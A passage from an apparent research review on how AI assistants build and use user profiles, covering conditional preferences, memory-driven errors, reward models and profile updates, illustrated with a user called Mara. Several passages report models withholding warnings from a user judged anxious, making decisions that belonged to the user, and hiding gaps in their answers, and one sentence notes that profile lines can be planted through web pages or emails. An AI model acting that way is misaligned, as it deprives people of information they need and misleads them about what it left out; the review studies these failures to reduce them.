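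On AlignX, the trained summaries raised reward accuracy to 60% when the writer received demographic details. When it received only the person's past choices or only their posts, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. After Chen and colleagues also trained the answering model, accuracy was 90% with demographic details, 53% with choices and 54% with posts. Demographics may be unusually informative in this benchmark, but a writer trained on such data would learn to rely on them and neglect people's choices and posts.

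*RLPF*, however, provides some evidence that training does not fill summaries with signs of group membership. If it did, Gemini should have become better at guessing people's age and sex from the summaries. After training, its accuracy fell from 27.4% to 24.6% on age and barely changed on sex, from 72.3% to 72.9%. But these summaries described lists of films, and a chat log reveals much more about a person.

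The researchers' main reply is that people can read the text and correct it. Nam and colleagues suggest inviting users to edit their summaries and removing sensitive information before training. Chen and colleagues say the summaries they inspected were mostly about style and topics, but concede that the training objective doesn't enforce this. Neither group asked the people described whether they accepted the wording, and people can reject a summary that predicts their preferences well. POPI's users were mostly simulated, and Nam and colleagues worked from an existing dataset.

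Without waiting for complaints, a designer could put Mara's trained profile through the same check as a prompted one, with a quotation beside each line and a mark on everything inferred. The designer would then temporarily remove any line about what kind of person she is, such as "anxious patient", and test the predictions without it. If they stay as accurate, the line is unnecessary. If they get worse, the designer could try a line about what she asked for instead, and let Mara choose between the two.

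## Keeping conditions and exceptions in the profile

Mara wrote "Keep it short" while debugging code, which she didn't need to mention because the assistant could see it. A profile writer can lose that context through a series of fair paraphrases, from "Mara asked for a short answer" to "Mara likes short answers" to "prefers short answers". The last version also applies when she asks about her medicine.

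Models overgeneralize like this from very little evidence. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models summarize a news article in two lines and then write notes about the user for later conversations. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, noted a preference for brevity in 45% of these conversations, although the user had only asked for one short summary. Cahyono identified such notes by words like "brief" and "concise", so some of them may have mentioned that the request was about this summary.

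A system can also keep the condition but get its scope wrong. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each preference as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". The system puts up to ten "global" preferences into every prompt and looks up the others when a request seems related. It treats a preference as global if the condition contains a word such as "always", or has fewer than three words and no term from a particular subject. "Work trip" has two words, so unless the system classifies it as a subject term, Mara's "price first" rule will be in the prompt when she books for her father, and the assistant will have to notice that the condition doesn't hold. Hao and colleagues point out that the system can still look up a global preference misfiled as conditional, but they describe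 no safeguard for a conditional preference misfiled as global.

### What a condition means

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) gives conditional preferences an exact form. It starts from an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables of about the same height, wood and price, not saying that any round table beats any square one. Most everyday preferences seem to hold only when all else is equal.

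To apply this to Mara's flights, let X be the ticket, Z the person she travels with, and Y everything else about the trip, such as the airline and the day. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y, given a particular companion z, if for all tickets $x_1, x_2$ and all other details $y_1, y_2$:

$$x_1 y_1 z \succeq x_2 y_1 z \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1 y_2 z \succeq x_2 y_2 z.$$

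The symbol ⪰ means "is at least as good as". In words, once we know who is travelling, Mara ranks the tickets the same way whatever the airline or the day. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, the companion is called a parent of the ticket. An arrow runs from each parent to the choice it affects, and each choice has a table with one ranking for every combination of its parents' values.

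| Who travels | Mara's ranking, all else equal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mara alone, for work | Cheap and basic ≻ expensive and comfortable | Week 4 |
| Mara and her father | Expensive and comfortable ≻ cheap and basic | Week 5 |
| Mara and a friend | Unknown | None |

The basic definition requires a ranking in every row, though Boutilier and colleagues also consider incomplete tables. An empty row is useful in a profile because it marks a case where the assistant should ask the user.

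The table combines price and comfort into a single choice between two tickets. If it ranked them separately, the rankings would be the same for both trips, because Mara would presumably always take the cheaper of two equally comfortable seats and the more comfortable of two equally priced ones. Those rankings wouldn't show which seat she prefers when the more comfortable one costs more, and that preference is all that changes between the trips. The assistant still can't tell from the combined table how much extra she would pay for her father's comfort.

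A choice can in turn be the parent of another. Suppose Mara likes overnight flights if she has a seat she can sleep in, and daytime flights otherwise. The assistant works from the top of the network down, taking the best option at each step given what is already settled. For a trip with her father, it picks the comfortable ticket and then the overnight flight. The two tables also rank the alternatives:

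$$\text{comfortable, overnight} \succ \text{comfortable, daytime} \succ \text{cheap, daytime} \succ \text{cheap, overnight}.$$

If the comfortable overnight seats have sold out, the assistant should book a comfortable seat at another time. Mara never said that comfort was more important than time. That priority comes from the structure, in which a preference about a parent always outranks one about its child. Boutilier and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. A profile writer that uses such a structure should check that Mara agrees with the priorities the structure creates.

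In these terms, "Mara prefers short answers" describes a choice with no parents, which implies that the length she wants doesn't depend on the subject, the risk or how hurried she is. Dropping the condition therefore adds a claim she never made. Under this definition, "price first" and "comfort matters more than price" also don't contradict each other. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one overall ranking satisfies every table as long as the arrows don't form a loop.

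### The arithmetic of a flat line

Suppose Mara makes 100 requests and wants short answers to 70 of them. A profile line that says she wants short answers, with no condition, is right 70 times. Now suppose the line has a condition instead, and the assistant correctly judges 90% of the time whether the condition holds.

| Line in the profile | Right on the 70 requests for short answers | Right on the 30 requests for full answers | Total |
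|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers short answers" | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Short or full, depending on the request | 63 | 27 | 90 |

The first profile fails on all 30 requests where she wanted detail, including those about her health decisions, so it is worse than its 70% accuracy may suggest. The conditional rule adds seven errors on easy requests, but it fails on only three of those 30.

Adding a condition doesn't always make a profile more accurate. With these assumptions, the conditional rule is more accurate only if the assistant recognizes the condition more often than the flat line is right. If Mara wanted short answers 95 times out of 100, the flat line would be right 95 times and the conditional rule still only 90.

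Even then, the conditional rule would be the better choice if a missing explanation were a little more than twice as bad as an unwanted one. The flat line would give her five answers that were too short, while the conditional rule would give her an average of 0.5 that were too short and 9.5 that were too long. A missing explanation probably is that much worse for a new medicine, but it may not be for a recipe.

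### Short answers that omit the warning

Cahyono's main experiment measures the harm a profile line can do when it leaves out conditions and exceptions. It uses 100 everyday decisions from 25 areas, including health, money, law and safety. Each comes with a few stored facts about the user, a question that doesn't mention the main risk, and two or three points the user needs to know. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

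Each of the five models answered every question twice with only the facts in memory, and twice with the line "Prefers short, simple answers" added. Two other models graded the answers without being shown which memory was used. A point counted as missing only if both graders marked it absent.

| Share of answers missing at least one critical point | Facts only | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
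| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Because Mara can complain about answers that are too long but not about omitted warnings she doesn't know exist, a profile writer that learns from her complaints would keep the line.

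Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all the models and several similar memory lines, such lines raised the chance of a missing point by 14 percentage points, but by only three when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. When the models cut material, they favoured critical points over optional ones. The omissions were avoidable even in short answers, since one 23-word answer from Gemini about the generator included a warning about distance from the house.

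The line about short answers also led some models to make choices that belonged to the user. Twenty of the decisions depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two small children. With only the facts in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With the line added, they did so in 3% to 38%.

Adding other entries around the line doesn't reliably weaken it. When Cahyono placed it among 18 ordinary notes, it kept at least 90% of its effect in three of the models. Such a line can also enter a profile from a web page or email that the assistant reads for the user, which is another reason to accept only the user's own messages as evidence.

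The experiment doesn't show that people would make worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, its plans were harmful or uninformed 20% of the time after answers based on the facts alone and 22% with the added line. This difference could be due to chance. But a capable model can supply the missing warning from its own knowledge, and a person with a generator in the rain may not be able to. Models also wrote and checked the decisions, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in the areas covered.

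### Traits from a single remark

In another part of the experiment, the user never says how the model should answer. While asking for help with a task such as organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu, the user mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms, and the model then writes its own notes. Four of the models recorded the remark in at least 99% of conversations, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%. When the user didn't make the remark, such notes appeared at most 5% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's note began "The user gets anxious easily" and recommended gentle, reassuring language.

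The remark was fairly general, so there was some reason to record it, but the note becomes a problem when it affects answers about something else. In a related test, DeepSeek's written reasoning included a decision to leave out information for the user's sake in 78% of cases when the user's anxiety was in memory from the start, and in 1% when it wasn't. One anxious user was about to complete the purchase of a house near a river. DeepSeek decided to avoid numbers, and its answer omitted that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days, which the buyer would presumably have wanted to know.

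The evidence that these self-written notes do harm is weaker than the evidence that models write them. Models missed critical points 3 to 14 percentage points more often after the conversation with the remark than when given only the facts. But some models gave less complete answers after any earlier conversation. Compared with the same conversation without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at eight percentage points.

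The profile writer could keep the setting by recording that Mara "said she was hopeless with forms while filling in a parking application". An assistant reading this has some reason to help her with the next form, and much less reason to withhold a deadline from her.

### Personal preferences in professional tasks

An assistant that acts on Mara's behalf fills in settings that she may never see. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, by Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), tests whether personal preferences affect such settings in tasks where they don't apply. In one example, the user likes to skim novels. When the assistant prepares to merge a large product catalogue for the user's work, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

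There are 105 scenarios from seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each set of memories reflects impatience, thrift, a love of simplicity, tolerance of risk or dislike of supervision. For every scenario, Dabas and colleagues list the settings that affect performance, safety, security or compliance. They then calculate a degradation rate:

$$r = \frac{\text{critical settings that changed for the worse}}{\text{all critical settings}}.$$

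A setting changes for the worse if the model chooses a good value without memories and a poorer one with them. With neutral memories, such as ordinary episodes from the user's private life, the average rate of these changes for the eight models ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. With memories that reflected one of the five traits, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. A line in Mara's profile such as "always puts price first" could lead the assistant to back up her company's data on the cheapest storage plan with too few retries.

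These are worst-case rates because Dabas and colleagues had a model revise each scenario over four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. They don't show how often ordinary memories cause such errors. Some memories also shared words with the settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

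Real software has similar settings. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. Using the same worst-case method, Dabas and colleagues made GPT-5.2 choose worse settings in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

### Lost conditions and ignored conditions

If the assistant gives Mara a three-line answer about her medicine, the profile writer may have dropped the condition "while debugging" from her preference for short answers. In that case the assistant followed the profile correctly, and a better profile would fix the problem. But the assistant may also have ignored the condition when the profile did include it, and a better profile wouldn't fix that.

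Dabas and colleagues found errors both in how the model used memories and in how memory systems stored them. In their main test, the model read every memory in full, including the personal setting it came from, so the errors came from the model and not from missing information. In a second test, they passed the same preferences through simulated conversations and three popular memory systems. These systems often removed the personal setting and stored the preference as a general instruction, so the model could not tell that it belonged to the user's private life.

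Dabas and colleagues also looked for a cause inside one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Memories of a user's trait shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show that trait in every action. When they pushed the activity back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of the 66 cases where the memories had caused an error. This model therefore seems to treat a description of someone's habits partly as an instruction.

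*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on writing formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Each model used between 38% and 86% of the preferences that human annotators had judged unsuitable for the recipient, such as humour in a loan application. All ten could recall every preference, so forgetting does not explain these errors. The model with the lowest rate also used only half of the suitable preferences, so it was probably ignoring preferences in general.

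A preference can be unsuitable for less obvious reasons. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of situations in which the stored preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user's prepaid wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when picking from four ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

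The other models behaved similarly. In their own answers, the eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and both answers suited their situations in only 4% to 18%. These figures exclude pairs in which an answer hedged by offering one option for each case. A user might be happy with a hedge, so the figures make the models look somewhat worse than they would in everyday use. But the models were recent and included GPT-6 Astra, so better models still have the problem.

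Judging whether a preference applies is harder when there are several at once. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models trailed people by about 40% at judging whether each of several preferences applied, even when the prompt told them to do so. In one case, a user wanted a gift for a cat, and unrelated preferences for lively reunions pushed the answer towards a party. Encouraging a model to personalize more can also make users like its answers less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users preferred the answer that drew on memory in 43% of comparisons with a cautious prompt and 35% with one that pushed for personalization.

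A designer can find out which fault Mara's assistant has by asking it the same health question with three versions of her profile. The first has no line about length, the second has the line with its condition, and the third has the line without the condition.

| No line | Line with condition | Flat line | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Full answer | Short answer | The profile, if it contains the flat line |
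| Full answer | Short answer | Short answer | The assistant, which ignores the condition |
| Short answer | Short answer | Short answer | Not the profile, since the assistant is brief without it |

Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. A good assistant can partly make up for a lost condition. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 usually kept the critical warnings even when the profile line had lost its condition, probably because almost anyone would want those warnings.

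### Writing the condition down

The simplest way to avoid losing a condition is to give every preference a field for it, as Hao and colleagues do. Their profiles for simulated users also show how exceptions can be handled. One user wants at most three sentences after saying "quick question" or "briefly", but a detailed derivation when the topic is complex mathematics. The profile puts both rules in a "conflict group" called response length. This shows that the rules can clash, but not which one applies if the user has a quick question about complex mathematics. That case and Mara's pharmacy visit both need a narrower condition, like the ones that refinement adds to a failing rule.

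Giving a profile a field for conditions doesn't guarantee that the conditions recorded there are correct. Hao and colleagues trained a small model to extract the pairs and compared its output with GPT-5.1's labels. The model found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of its entries matched a label. They accept this because a later step ranks the entries and passes on only the most relevant. The ranking matters because an assistant that received every extracted preference completed 50.9% of its tasks, compared with 54.3% for one with no memory.

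A profile's format can also affect whether the assistant follows it. The assistant in these tests was an 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and it often treated condition-and-action pairs as background data instead of instructions. It followed prose summaries more readily, although the benchmark's prompt was designed for them. It therefore seems sensible to store the fields separately, so that software can check them, and to show the assistant a sentence such as "When Mara is debugging code, keep the answer short."

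A condition can also be too narrow. If the profile limits Mara's preference for short answers to "when Mara is fixing a Python error at work", the assistant may give her a long answer about a spreadsheet formula. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether models extend a preference to a new situation where the same reason applies. Current models tended not to do so on their own, though a reminder helped. Recording the reason makes this easier. If the profile includes "My father is coming", the assistant has some grounds for choosing a comfortable hotel as well as a comfortable flight.

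Keeping the situation with the quotation makes it possible to correct a wrong condition. "Keep it short" alone supports both the unconditional line and the conditional one. If a note says Mara was debugging, she or a later model can see where the condition came from. The note also helps a system find the right line. Hao and colleagues search for preferences by comparing a new request with the message in which the user expressed them. This works if that message also contains the task. "Keep it short" doesn't resemble a request about code, so the stored text would have to include the request before it. This makes the profile longer, and the main test by Dabas and colleagues shows that a model can ignore the situation even when it is included.

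### Stopping a preference from spreading

The remaining remedies apply when the assistant answers. The easiest is to instruct it to use only the preferences that fit. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, this cut the use of unsuitable preferences from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2, while the use of suitable ones fell by less than four percentage points. Such instructions worked less well where the mismatch was harder to see. A prompt that told GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories.

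A relevance filter goes further by removing unrelated lines before the assistant sees them. Dabas and colleagues tried one, and it removed every harmful memory from their scenarios, where private life and work were clearly separate. They then tested it on 50 cases with less obvious connections. For example, a memory that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics matters for planning meals because Singer argues against eating animals. In these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

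A filter would also miss Mara's most common problem. Both of her lines about travel are relevant to any flight, so a filter that only compares subjects would keep both without determining which one applies. It could help with "keep it short" only if that line still mentioned debugging, because without that condition the line is relevant to every answer.

Cahyono tested a different approach, in which the model first sees only the question and the stored facts, and lists one to three points the user must know. It then reads the user's preferences and writes a short answer that includes those points. Cahyono compared this with a single instruction never to leave out important information and to mention when details were missing. In both tests, the memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple.

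| Share of answers missing a critical point | No remedy | Instruction | Points listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The instruction mostly led to answers that disclosed gaps without filling them. The share of answers with an unannounced gap fell to between 2% and 8%, but much of the content was still missing. Listing the points first, which takes one extra call to the model, restored more of it in four of the five models and left unannounced gaps in at most 5% of answers. None of the models gave answers as complete as those it had given with the facts alone.

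This method protects Mara whether the profile has lost the condition or the assistant ignores it, because the first step runs without the preference. The profile writer has to separate facts, such as "is deciding whether to start a medicine", from preferences, such as "wants short answers", so that the facts go into the first step and the preferences into the second. But the method protects only information that almost anyone would need. It would probably produce a warning about her numb hand, but it would do little for her father's seat, which depends on a preference found only in the profile.

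For Mara, the most useful combination is probably a condition in every line and a list of essential points before any answer about health, money or safety. Two of her lines would then look like this:

> When Mara is debugging code, keep the answer short. She said "Keep it short" while fixing a bug at work. This line doesn't cover other subjects.

> When Mara's father travels with her, put comfort before price. She gave the reason while booking a trip: "my father is coming." Ask her before applying this to other companions.

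## Giving the profile to a model

The simplest way to use Mara's profile is to put it in the assistant's prompt, ahead of her request. The assistant can also write several answers and have a reward model, given the profile, pick the best one. Another option is to turn the profile into a short checklist for the question she has just asked. Finally, a developer can use the profile to produce examples and train the assistant on them.

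These methods have different drawbacks, and a mistake in the profile affects each one differently. Suppose Mara's profile contains the line "prefers short answers", without the condition under which she prefers them.

| Where the profile goes | Main cost | What the faulty line can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's prompt | More text to read with every request | Shorten any answer until someone corrects the line |
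| A reward model | Several answers to write and score for each one Mara sees | Reject the full answer before she sees it |
| A checklist | An extra model call for each question, and perhaps training | Become a firm requirement for some questions and disappear from others |
| Training data | Many sample answers and a training run | Change the assistant itself, so that correcting the profile may not be enough |

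### In the prompt

Putting the profile in the prompt requires no training, and if Mara corrects a line, the next answer can reflect the change. The main risk is that the assistant applies preferences where they don't belong. Even relevant details don't always improve an answer.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to generate an editable profile of themselves and collect 100 of their recent requests. They also entered events from the past month. For each request, a model wrote two answers, one using nine entries retrieved from this material and one without them. The participants then chose the answer they preferred.

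When the prompt told the model to use memories where they were relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%. The rest were ties. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model that wrote both answers | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
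| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 60% | 10% |

These figures don't measure how often a profile helps in everyday use, because a model selected the 15 of each person's 100 requests where the memories had changed the answer most. Participants might hardly have noticed a difference on many of the others.

### Five days of advice

A single comparison can't show how a profile affects someone who uses the assistant every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, with a set topic each day, such as setting boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first had no information about the person, the second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which grew each day, and the third received a description that Gemini 3.1 Pro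 had written from a long survey the person filled in beforehand.

People noticed the personalization, but it changed little else. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. The groups didn't differ clearly in how much they regretted sharing information. At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household item, and all groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

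The accumulating summaries may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 for people whose chatbot had no information. They didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have realized they were sharing more. Each summary could therefore lead people to disclose more material for the next one. But the difference is small, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

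After five days, people whose chatbot had the survey description were about as comfortable asking friends and experts for advice as they had been at the start, while people in the other two groups were less comfortable. The difference between the survey group and the group whose chatbot had no information was statistically significant only for asking experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on survey data may seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation.

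In the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions on how to personalize may explain the gap. They also mention that people may have disliked being known so well, but on the first day the chatbot that would later receive summaries had only the instructions and knew nothing about anyone. A designer who wants to know what Mara's profile contributes should therefore compare it with an empty profile under the same instructions.

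### Ten answers to one question

A profile can also narrow the range of answers an assistant gives. Mara would have trouble noticing this, since she normally sees one answer at a time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, measured it by asking the same question ten times and having a model group the answers that would be equally useful to the user. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group j, the variety of the answers is their entropy:

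$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers are equivalent, and rises as they spread more evenly over more groups. Suppose Mara asks for one idea for a team outing. Without her profile, the model suggests a museum in four of ten answers, a boat trip in three, a cooking class in two and a walk in one. The entropy is 1.85 bits. If her profile includes "price first", and the model then suggests the walk in eight answers and the museum in two, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

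Tan and colleagues built 1,000 test cases from preferences that people had expressed in real chatbot conversations. Each case paired a preference with a question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, if someone wrote one kind of program in Python, the question might be about which programming language to use for something else. The preference was still a reasonable answer, but not one the question required. They then mixed the original conversation with unrelated ones to make a longer history.

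With five memory systems and six models, including GPT-6 Sol, entropy was on average 34.1% lower than without any history. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases, up from 6%. With the complete history, average entropy was slightly higher than with no history, although it fell for Claude Haiku 4.5. A likely explanation is that a preference is easy to overlook in a long conversation, while a memory system extracts it and places it beside the question. A short written profile does the same, so it may also narrow the answers.

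None of the simple remedies closed the gap. Asking for diverse answers had little effect. Rewording the question in ten ways increased the variety, but did so both with and without memory. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, helped only up to a point. A larger history generally reduced the loss. With one system, MemoryOS, memory reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten by an average of 1.27 when the history held only the original conversation, and by 0.40 when it also included up to 100 others.

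The test probably shows a larger effect than Mara would usually see, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had produced varied answers without memory. A user may also want less variety. If someone knows only Python, ten recommendations of Python may be better than a mix of languages. But if Mara is looking for ideas, the assistant could answer once with her profile and once without it, then show her both.

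### Scoring answers with the profile

With a reward model, the assistant can write several answers and choose one to show Mara, instead of relying on its first attempt. Writing the extra answers takes more compute. The method works only if the reward model accurately predicts which answer suits her, and ordinary reward models are poor at this.

One reason is that reward models seem to treat personal details as a sign of quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the answer people preferred in 58.8% of cases when it was given only the request and the answers. When it was also given the memories saved about them, its accuracy fell to 52.9%, below the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the answer written without memories. With the memories, it chose the personalized answer in 81% of pairs, although people preferred that answer in only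 45%. Mara's assistant might therefore mention her father in answers where he is irrelevant.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with longer histories. It used questions people had posted, each with a list of points the person wanted the answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models could pick the first answer. Their "user profile" is the ten most relevant of the person's earlier posts, so it is closer to a transcript than to a written profile.

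| What the reward model received besides the question and answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | At most 75.94% |
| The person's earlier posts | Lower than with nothing |
| The points the person wanted covered | 97.78% to 99.09% |

The reward models could therefore identify a suitable answer when given the person's preferences, but the earlier posts didn't provide those preferences in a form the models could use. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to training. Ordinary reward models are trained only on questions and answers, so a long personal history is unlike their training data. PLUS reduces this mismatch by training its reward model on written summaries.

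A reward model with no information about the person would be right half the time if the two answers differed only in how well they suited that person. An accuracy of 76% suggests that the answers also differed in other ways. Human annotators rated the unsuitable answers somewhat lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. Ma and colleagues also suggest that some of the points would appeal to almost anyone.

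A reward model that is better at choosing the right answer from such pairs may not be much better at guiding an assistant. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a small model, then ranked the reward models by how well their chosen answers covered the person's points. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by benchmark accuracy was only 0.26. That was higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models it could easily be chance.

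### A checklist for each question

Ma and colleagues propose a planner, a model trained to read the question and the earlier posts and predict which points the person wants covered. The reward model then receives these points instead of the posts. This recovered the accuracy lost by adding the posts, and often made the reward model more accurate than it was with no information about the person.

In one example, a doctoral student is bored with their research and asks whether to tell the supervisor. The list includes how to communicate with the supervisor, how the possible methods compare, and how the change would affect productivity. The suitable answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a new direction. The other answer gives sensible advice about the research but hardly mentions the supervisor.

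A planner could do the same with Mara's profile. If she asked whether to switch to another medicine, the list might include the reasons for and against, the side effects and the points to raise with her doctor. The planner should leave out "price first", because she said it about a work trip. A faulty line in the profile has no effect on questions where the planner leaves it out. But if the planner lists "keep the answer short", the reward model gets no quotation or condition that would cast doubt on it. The list is short enough for the assistant to show Mara when the decision is important.

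A list of criteria doesn't determine how much each one matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 predicted people's choices with 58.1% accuracy when asked directly and 59.6% when given explicit criteria. A simple statistical model did much better by learning from people's choices how much weight to give each criterion:

$$P(\text{prefers the answer with memories}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_j\Big).$$

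One version of the model had twelve features. Most values $x_j$ compare the two answers on one feature, such as length or unsupported assumptions about the person. The model learns the weights $w_j$ and the constant b, and σ again turns the total into a probability. This method reached 72.8% accuracy on people not included in the training data. That is close to the retest agreement of 73.9% for strong preferences, although only ten people were retested.

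The two largest weights were for the number of headings and the length of the answer, which are unrelated to memory. People tended to prefer answers with more headings and longer answers. The next largest weights were for how relevant the memories were to the request and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the person. Accuracy was 62.5% with only the memory features and 67.0% with only the others.

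The weights are the same for everyone, so the model predicts when people in general will like a personalized answer. If Mara dislikes headings, the model will still favour them. The test also covered only 291 pairs in which people had a strong preference, and a model may be less accurate when the choice is closer.

### Profiles as training data

Training can teach an assistant to use profiles better. Jin, Xu and colleagues did this with messages from WildChat users in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). A model first used each user's conversation history to write a description of their preferences, called a persona. The researchers then used the personas in two training methods that both start from pairs of answers and make the better answer more likely.

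The first method relies on what users say after a poor answer. About 27% of the messages in WildChat are renewed attempts that include feedback, such as a request for more detail. The model rewrites its answer to follow the feedback, and the rewrite becomes the better answer in the pair. The second method needs no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair. Generating so many answers takes a lot of compute, but this method can learn from requests that users never followed up.

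Jin and colleagues tested the resulting models on later conversations with 100 users. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new answer.

| Model and training | Better suited to the user | Same, with persona in the prompt | Followed the request better | Same, with persona in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 38.2% | 39.8% | 30.6% | 29.2% |
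| Trained with rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 54.2% | 43.3% | 42.8% |
| Trained on rewrites after feedback | 54.6% | 62.5% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Trained with rewards that use the persona | 61.0% | 62.3% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The persona hardly helped the untrained model. After the model was trained on the rewrites, the persona raised its score for suiting the user by almost eight points, so the model had apparently learned to use such descriptions. However, the persona made the model slightly worse at following the request in every row of the table. Much of the improvement in suiting the user came from general training, since rewards that ignored the persona raised that score by 14.5 points, compared with 22.8 for rewards that used it.

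The judge wrote its own summary of each user's preferences and used it to decide which answer suited that user. The scores therefore measure how well models agree about what the user wants. Ten people also judged a sample of the answers and preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama model's in 73% and 74% of cases, but they were judging on behalf of the WildChat users. *PRISM-X* provides better evidence. Akbulut and colleagues report that people in that study preferred answers from models fine-tuned on preference data to answers from models that received user information only in the prompt.

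An error in one person's profile probably does little harm when the training data includes more than a thousand users, as Jin and colleagues' did. An error repeated across many profiles is more serious. If the profile writer regularly drops the conditions from preferences, the assistant could learn from thousands of examples that a line about short answers applies everywhere, and restoring the condition in Mara's profile wouldn't undo that training.

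The filtering step could make this worse. Some filtering seems necessary, because training on the rewrites raised the overall score by about 23 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. But one filter discards a rewrite if the reward model, given the persona, scores it lower than the original answer. Suppose Mara asks for the full reasoning about her medicine and the model rewrites its short answer at length. If the persona includes the line "prefers short answers", the reward model may score the rewrite lower, and the filter would then discard an example that shows the line is wrong. A developer could avoid this by checking a rewrite only for general quality when it follows an explicit request from the user.

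## Keeping the profile up to date

A profile that is accurate when a model writes it may be wrong a few weeks later. After Mara's steak in week 6, the assistant has to decide what to do with the line about her not eating meat, and the right edit depends on facts she hasn't mentioned.

### One steak, four explanations

Besides a changed diet, a single exception or a separate rule for weekends, the steak has a fourth possible explanation. The profile writer may have misread her, since some people call a thick slice of cauliflower a steak. Her sentence fits all four, so the assistant should ask:

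> Was Saturday's steak meat? If so, should I suggest meat recipes from now on, only on some occasions, or not at all?

| What happened | Mara's answer | Edit to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference changed | "From now on." | Retire the line from week 3, but keep it with its dates |
| She made an exception | "Not at all, it was my birthday." | Leave the line as it is |
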